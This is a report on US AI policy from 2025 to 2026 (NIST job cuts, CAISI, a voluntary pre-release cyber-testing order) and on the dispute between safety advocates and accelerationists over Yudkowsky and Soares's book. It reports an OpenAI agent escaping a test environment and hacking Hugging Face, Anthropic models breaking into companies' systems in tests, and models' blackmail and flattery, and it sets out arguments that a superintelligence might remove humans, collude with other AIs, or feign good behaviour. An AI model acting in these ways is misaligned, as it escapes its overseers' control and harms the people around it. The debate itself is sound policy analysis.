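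On the same day, Trump released his AI Action Plan, the strategy he had asked for in January. Goldman (2025), in *Trump's AI agenda hands Silicon Valley the win*, described the launch event in Washington as a victory lap for the accelerationists. She thought they had almost entirely displaced both the people who worked on fairness and those who warned of existential risk. She guessed that if either group made a comeback, it would be because something had gone wrong and the public had pushed back, and that philosophical arguments would have little to do with it.

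### The job cuts and the new name

On February 19, 2025, the month before Knight's report, Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that all of NIST's probationary employees, who are generally in their first year, expected to be dismissed soon, and that the cuts would gut the institute. The cuts would reportedly affect 497 of the roughly 3,400 people at the agency, including 74 postdoctoral researchers and more than half the staff of the program that subsidizes American chip manufacturing. The institute was especially exposed because it was so new that most of its employees were still on probation.

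Meyer (2025) collected objections to the cuts in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration's reported targeting of standards agency*. Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy said the savings would be trivial and the country would lose the "eyes and ears" it needed to spot nuclear and biological risks from AI. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called the cuts "a gift to China". The cuts also seemed inconsistent with Lutnick's confirmation hearing three weeks earlier, where he praised NIST's scientists and said he wanted the world to follow American AI standards.

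Frazier (2025) argued in *A Self-Imposed AI Brain Drain* that the administration would be firing people it needed for its own plans, because NIST carries out policies that others have chosen and does not set the country's AI strategy. He was answering the argument, which a supporter might make, that AI would advance faster without staff who were unusually averse to risk. He also expected state legislators to pass more AI laws if they saw federal expertise disappearing, which the White House wanted to avoid.

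NIST actually dismissed 73 probationary employees in the first week of March, about one-seventh of the number reported, and 42 of them worked in the chip offices. No technical staff were among them, according to Axios (2025). The count excludes people who left voluntarily, such as the institute's director, Elizabeth Kelly, who had announced her departure in early February. But the prediction that the cuts would end the institute was wrong.

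In June 2025 Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. He said it would evaluate and enhance American AI systems while making sure they "remain secure to our national security standards", as quoted in The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026). The new name omitted the word "safety", but the center's job still included testing models for dangers, at least those to national security.

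The consortium kept its old name for almost another year. On May 29, 2026, NIST announced that it had become the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium and would concentrate on measurement, innovation and adoption, including the use of American AI. This followed a recommendation in the Action Plan. Existing members did not have to reapply, but they had to sign another amendment to their agreements. NIST gave the work to six task groups:

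- One drafts standards for testing whether an AI system meets its design requirements and suits its intended use.
- One develops tools for assessing the risks and impacts of AI.
- One identifies gaps and open questions in the science of evaluation.
- One studies misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, faulty reasoning and vulnerability to attack, with the aim of making language models usable for intelligence analysis.
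- One writes templates for documenting datasets, models and tests.
- One shares methods for evaluating AI where it bears on chemical and biological security. NIST described this as a restart of a group from the old consortium.

Safety researchers would recognize most of this list. The chemical and biological group deals with one of their main fears, that a model could help someone make a weapon. NIST revived that group after the administration had taken "safety" out of the consortium's name. The group that studies misinformation has "bias effects" in its title, but none of the six has discrimination as its stated subject.

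Outsiders will find it hard to learn what the groups do. In 2023 NIST promised that the consortium's work would be "open and transparent". Under the amended agreement, members may describe their participation only in a prescribed statement, and NIST asks them to submit opinion articles for clearance before publication.

### The return to testing

By then the White House had changed its mind about testing, mainly because of an Anthropic model called Mythos. Officials considered Mythos a national security risk because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and they opposed Anthropic's plan to extend access from about 50 companies to 120. At the same time, the administration was in court defending its attempt to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" for refusing to let the Pentagon use its models for every lawful purpose. Platformer described one set of officials working to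 phase Anthropic's models out of government while another worked to spread them.

On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI would let it test their models before release. OpenAI and Anthropic had made similar deals with the institute in 2024, which the government had since renegotiated to fit Trump's directives, according to Miami Herald's *US government to test AI models, expand oversight*, which cites Politico. CAISI's new director, Chris Fall, said that "independent, rigorous measurement science" was essential to understanding frontier AI, the most advanced models. Fall replaced Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher whom the White House had removed after four days, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

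A broader policy took longer. Trump canceled a signing ceremony on May 21 because he disliked the text, telling reporters he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China, PBS reported. He signed a version without ceremony on June 2. Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up the following process:

1. Officials develop a classified benchmark of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks and related tasks.
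2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
3. A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government choose together which partners get early access, so that they can strengthen the defenses of critical infrastructure.

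Every step is voluntary for the developer. Some officials had spoken of an "FDA for AI", named after the agency that approves medicines, but Tech Policy Press pointed out that Trump ruled out mandatory licensing or preclearance. Platformer had raised the fear in May that the government would use reviews to block models it considered "woke". The order partly addresses this fear because it gives the government no power to block a release, though companies that depend on federal contracts might still give in to informal pressure.

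Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in Trump's White House, called the order a fairly major win for the administration's "safety contingent" and a loss for David Sacks and the accelerationists. He thought the order was a mistake because it prepared the way for licensing and kept the details secret. Dave Kasten, another policy specialist, found the 30 days a reasonable compromise but saw a gap, because the period starts when a model is released to partners, and Anthropic had been using Mythos internally for about a month before the government knew of it. Both reactions appear in Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*.

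CAISI gained little from the new interest in its subject. The order gives the decisions to the NSA and mentions NIST only as an agency to consult. That June, officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while they carried out the order, according to a Wall Street Journal story described in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The Commerce Department had already removed details of the May testing agreements from its website without explanation, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported. The pause also worried some Republicans, and Senator Budd raised it in a letter to two senior White House officials (Office of Senator Budd, 2026).

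The administration finalized its cybersecurity tests in early August, days after disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI reported that one of its agents had escaped a testing environment and hacked into the AI company Hugging Face, and Anthropic reported that its models had broken into three companies' systems during tests. A White House official did not immediately say what the government would measure or how it would report the results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). The White House had still not published the framework on September 10, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

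The administration had thus reversed its position on whether the government should examine powerful models before their release, which Biden had wanted and Trump's officials had mocked. Unlike under Biden's policy, companies can now decline to take part. Trump's order also covers only cyber capabilities, so it would not apply to a model that discriminated against job applicants. A benchmark of hacking skill would also not show whether a model is likely to use that skill against its developer's wishes, as OpenAI's agent had apparently done.

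## The dispute between safety advocates and accelerationists

On September 5, 2025, Wired published "The Doomers Who Insist AI Will Kill Us All", Steven Levy's article about a forthcoming book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Yudkowsky and Soares think that AI much smarter than people would almost certainly kill everyone. Levy suspected that their scenarios were "too bizarre to be true", but he was not sure they were wrong. He found their plan for preventing such a disaster even less plausible.

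Yudkowsky did more than anyone to start AI safety as a field. In 2000 he founded an institute to build superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms every human at almost every mental task, but he later decided that such a machine would be deadly. The institute is now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Soares is its president. Many safety researchers disagree with both men about how likely disaster is and what to do about it.

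### The argument of the book

Yudkowsky and Soares, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, conclude that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques, "then everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". Their reasoning, which Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, sets out in detail, runs roughly as follows:

1. Superintelligence is possible, and somebody will eventually build it. No law of physics reserves high intelligence for brains, and companies have strong financial reasons to try.
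2. Engineers grow AI systems instead of designing them. A training process adjusts billions of numbers until the system performs well, and nobody can read those numbers and tell how it will behave.
3. Training a system to succeed also trains it to pursue goals. The chess program Stockfish presumably feels nothing, but it defends its queen and lays traps as if it wanted to win.
4. The goals will differ from the ones developers intended. Evolution favored people who survived and reproduced, and those people turned out to like ice cream and sex with contraception.
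5. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and with nobody able to interfere. A superintelligence would therefore have reason to remove humans even if it bore them no malice.
6. It would succeed, because it could think thousands of times faster than people, copy itself in minutes and use technology that nobody had anticipated.
7. Developers get one try. They can test their methods on weak systems, but the methods must work the first time on a system strong enough to kill everyone.

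Konstantinou reports in *Move Fast and Kill All Humans* that Yudkowsky puts the chance of doom at 99.5 percent and Soares puts it "above 95 percent". These figures are very high for an argument with so many steps. To be 95 percent sure of a conclusion that depends on five independent claims, a person must be about 99 percent sure of each one. The claims in this argument are not fully independent, but several are about machines that nobody has built.

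The conclusion is also conditional, and the authors give no date. The writer Matthew Yglesias doubts that superintelligence is imminent and thinks the odds of survival are above zero, but he agrees that building it with present knowledge would be profoundly dangerous. Mowshowitz quotes him in *Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Anyone Dies*.

### The worldwide ban

Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to stop the work everywhere. MIRI's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, offers sample terms, with numbers that its writers call guesses. An international agency would regulate each training run according to the number of arithmetic operations it used:

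- Below 10^22 operations, developers could train without permission.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24, they would have to report the run in advance and supply the code. The agency could refuse or pause it, but 30 days of silence would count as approval.
- Above 10^24, training would be illegal, except where two-thirds of the agency's executive council allowed it for purposes such as medicine or self-driving cars.

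Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a facility open to inspectors. Sixteen H100s running at full theoretical speed would need two years to reach the training limit of 10^24 operations, so a hidden cluster just under the size limit could not quickly train a forbidden model. It could, however, pass the reporting threshold in about a week.

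MIRI's fuller proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would postpone superintelligence for "potentially decades". In that time, better algorithms would let people do more with fewer chips. Konstantinou points out that the human brain runs on about 20 watts, so a dangerous system might one day fit in a building that no inspector would notice. The draft treaty allows the agency to lower its limits at short notice and restrict research, but finding smaller clusters would require more surveillance. Yudkowsky has also said that governments should be willing to destroy illegal data centers, even at the risk of war with a nuclear power, which people are unlikely to accept unless they largely share his estimate of the risk from AI.

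### What reviewers disputed

The most useful criticism came from Collier, who also worries about superintelligence. *More Was Possible* argues that the claim about only one try depends on a sudden leap from manageable to overwhelming AI, and that this leap is given little defense. If AI improves steadily, developers can learn from systems only slightly weaker than the dangerous ones. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make a similar point using Microsoft, which nobody could easily shut down but which could not conquer the world. They expect AI systems to spend a long time in that middle range, where people can still correct mistakes.

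A safety researcher who sides with the authors answered Collier in *Contra Collier on IABIED*. He compares superintelligence to an asteroid heading for Earth. Engineers' existing knowledge of spacecraft would help, but they would still have only one chance to deflect it. He also points out that the AI in the book's fictional scenario can't improve itself much until it has defeated humanity. Collier later agreed that some of her wording was too strong, but she still thinks the scenario needs a radical break between the first dangerous system and its predecessors.

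Both are partly right. Gradual progress would give developers more practice, but there would still be a first system capable of taking over. The disagreement is about how much that practice would resemble handling such a system. A weak system might behave well simply because rebellion would fail, and developers could not tell this from its behavior. This makes the danger serious but does not make failure 95 percent likely.

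Barnett and his coauthors, who founded the automation company Mechanize, also dispute the comparison with evolution. Natural selection can shape a brain only indirectly, through genes that contain none of what the animal learns in its lifetime. Training adjusts every connection in an artificial network directly, so the Mechanize founders expect developers to get much closer to the behavior they train for. They add that their opponents' examples of "alien" behavior, such as blackmail, flattery and the chatbot Grok's antisemitism, are all recognizably human. And they call the theory unfalsifiable, because its defenders can dismiss any amount of friendly behavior as an act.

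Yudkowsky and Soares answer that developers trained chatbots to sound friendly, so friendliness tells us little about what the system would do with real power. This is a fair point, but it isn't strong evidence that the system would be hostile. The objection about humanlike motives is less reassuring than it seems, since many people would be dangerous if they were far more capable than everyone else.

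Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* focuses more on whether a hostile superintelligence could win. It accepts that AI may become smarter than people, but doubts that intelligence brings that much power. It argues that the Manhattan Project's physicists were cleverer than the politicians they worked for, who stayed in charge because they controlled the money, the factories and the army. Biology and war also involve many uncertainties that only slow experiments can resolve. And people could ask other AI systems for help, so a rogue machine would have to outwit humans advised by the second-best AI.

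The authors reply that a superintelligence would learn far more from existing data and design its first experiments to speed up later ones. They also say that nobody knows how to keep the other AI systems on humanity's side, and that those systems might collude. So this objection partly depends on solving alignment, because a single rogue system is much less frightening if developers can make most systems trustworthy.

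Kraus also thinks people behave unrealistically in the fictional scenario. Its AI, Sable, can solve the Riemann hypothesis, which was perhaps the most important open problem in mathematics when the book came out, yet its makers do no real safety testing and governments have no meaningful rules. In reality, by late 2026 companies and governments were testing models for dangerous abilities, though imperfectly, and the public was arguing about them constantly. The book predicted warnings but expressed doubt that humanity would respond well. The response so far has been more active than in the story but far short of the ban the book calls for.

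### The accelerationists' case

Accelerationists think that delaying AI also causes deaths. Marc Andreessen wrote in his 2023 *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", because AI could prevent deaths from disease, accidents and war. About 60 million people die each year, roughly 0.7 percent of the world's 8.3 billion. Suppose, very generously, that advanced AI would prevent all of those deaths from the day it arrived. Counting only people alive today, a one-year delay would still be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.7 percentage points.

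On the same assumption, a 30-year ban would result in about 1.8 billion deaths, so it would have to lower the risk by about 22 percentage points to be justified. Anyone who agrees with Soares about the odds should accept the ban, while someone who puts the risk at 10 percent should reject it but might still accept a delay of a year or two. The calculation leaves out future generations, which would favor caution, and every benefit of AI other than survival. Even so, Andreessen's argument is much stronger against MIRI's proposal than against a few months of testing.

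David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, put more weight on competition with China. At Davos in January 2026, he called American pessimism about AI a "self-inflicted injury" and said that 1,200 different state laws could make the country lose the race (Bove, 2026, *America could ‘lose the AI race’ because of too much ‘pessimism’*). He cited a survey in which 83 percent of Chinese respondents, but only 39 percent of Americans, thought AI was more beneficial than harmful. The survey doesn't show that optimism produces better AI, and Americans led the field despite their pessimism. Sacks's argument about conflicting state laws is stronger, because they do cost companies money. But if Yudkowsky and Soares are right, it doesn't matter which country builds superintelligence first.

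In October 2025 Sacks also repeated the charge of regulatory capture that Vance had made in Paris, this time against Anthropic by name. He accused the company of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a "state regulatory frenzy" that hurt startups, according to Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. He was responding to a post by Jack Clark, an Anthropic cofounder. The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reported that Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas. *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) describes how Amodei published a rebuttal and the investor Reid Hoffman defended the company.

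The charge fits poorly with California's SB 53, the main law Anthropic had just supported. The law's heaviest requirements apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which includes Anthropic and its largest rivals but not startups. Anthropic could still benefit from rules that suit the way it already works. That is a reason to read its proposals closely, but it does not show that the company is lying about its fears.

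Fortune (2025) reported that Sacks went further in November, saying that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" funded with $1 billion from effective altruist billionaires had manufactured the public's distrust of AI. Effective altruists have spent a lot on AI safety, but this doesn't show that their money caused the distrust, because people also worry about their jobs, their privacy and their children.

### Had the doomers been wrong?

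On August 9, 2025, two days after OpenAI released GPT-5, Sacks wrote that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". The economics blog Marginal Revolution reprinted his post with approval in *David Sacks is correct* (2025). Sacks said doomers had predicted a "rapid take-off", in which the leading model would improve itself and leave its rivals behind. Instead, he argued, five American companies had models of similar quality and kept overtaking one another. He added that models were specializing, that open-source ones offered most of the capability at a fraction of the cost, and that all of them still needed people to set their goals and check their work. He called this a "Goldilocks" situation, partly because competition would stop any company or government from controlling everything.

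GPT-5 had disappointed many people, and some safety advocates were relieved. But Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, which introduces interviews with leading figures in the field, found those figures no less worried. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said their case "isn't about imminence". Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, noted that experts once expected human-level AI to be many decades away and now mostly expected it within 20 years. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of the forecast *AI 2027*, called the statements by Sacks and his White House colleague Sriram Krishnan "deranged and/or dishonest".

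Sacks had a point about competition, since the leading American companies have stayed within months of one another. But a takeoff was supposed to happen once AI could do most AI research, and in August 2025 it could not, so the prediction had not yet been tested. Sacks acknowledged that the situation could change. By late 2026, AI agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. That November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* sharply shortened the forecasts of Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project. Its authors all thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed down. That is still a forecast, but the claim that events had refuted the doomers looks premature.

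### Why two camps are too few

Amodei fits neither camp. In September 2025 he called himself "relatively an optimist" and gave a 25 percent chance that things would go "really, really badly". His figure is not directly comparable with Yudkowsky's because it covers several kinds of disaster, not only extinction. That estimate is likely to sound too pessimistic to accelerationists. MIRI sees him as part of the danger because he believes the risk is that high and still builds frontier models, regardless of his argument about a race to the top.

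Amodei's quarrel with Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, shows how much the label "doomer" bothers him. In May 2025 Amodei warned that AI might eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within five years. In June Huang said he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said, and accused him of believing AI was so frightening that only Anthropic should build it. Amodei called that an "outrageous lie". He said it made him angry when people called him a doomer, because his father had died of an illness that became far more treatable a few years later. By August Fortune (2025) was describing a "war of words" and placing Sacks between the two men. Their dispute was also commercial, since Huang wanted to sell advanced chips to China and Amodei wanted strict controls on those sales.

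Republicans split over whether to block state AI laws. In May 2025 the House passed a tax and spending bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI regulations. Accelerationists wanted the ban, but Senators Josh Hawley and Marsha Blackburn objected, as did 17 Republican governors. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, who had voted for the bill, said she had not known the ban was in it. Amodei called the ban "far too blunt an instrument". On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

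Those Republicans talked about children, performers whose voices AI could copy, and the right of states to govern themselves. Few of them were worried about superintelligence. Trump returned to state AI laws in December with an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge them in court. That month Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, called for more limits on data centers, and Senator Bernie Sanders, far to his left, wanted a moratorium on building them.

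Safety advocates were also divided among themselves. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed it, as did Steve Bannon. Amodei did not sign, and doing so would have been hard to reconcile with Anthropic's strategy and his opposition to a general halt. The short statement left out how anyone would enforce a prohibition, or how scientists could agree that a machine was safe before someone built it. MIRI proposes enforcement through the international agency and chip inspections. Collier reports that more mainstream safety organizations consider such policies impossible to carry out and think they would mean giving up valuable research on existing models.

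### Elections and the Pentagon

By 2026, both sides of the dispute were spending heavily on elections. Leading the Future, a group of political committees, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped to fund it. It supports candidates who want a single, light national framework for AI instead of separate state laws. Two former members of Congress, the Republican Chris Stewart and the Democrat Brad Carson, organized a rival network for candidates who favor stronger safeguards. Anthropic gave $20 million to their group, Public First Action, in February 2026.

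Anthropic's conflict with the Pentagon reached a crisis the same month. The company had a defense contract worth up to $200 million, but refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded access for every lawful purpose. When Anthropic refused, Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products. Hegseth moved to designate the company a supply chain risk, a label the government normally applies to firms connected with foreign adversaries, and Anthropic sued.

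Hegseth's position was partly reasonable, because a private company's executives should not ordinarily decide what an elected government's armed forces may do. Amodei replied that current models were too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons and that surveillance law had not caught up with AI. Even if Hegseth was right about who should decide, the Pentagon could have bought from another company instead of applying the label, which also threatened Anthropic's business with other defense contractors.

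The two sides were fighting over which humans would control an obedient superintelligence, and neither side's position depended on whether one would escape human control. Konstantinou had raised the worry about who would control AI in his review of Yudkowsky and Soares. He wrote that he was less afraid that alignment would prove impossible than that it would succeed and powerful AI would then serve a handful of executives, investors and military leaders.
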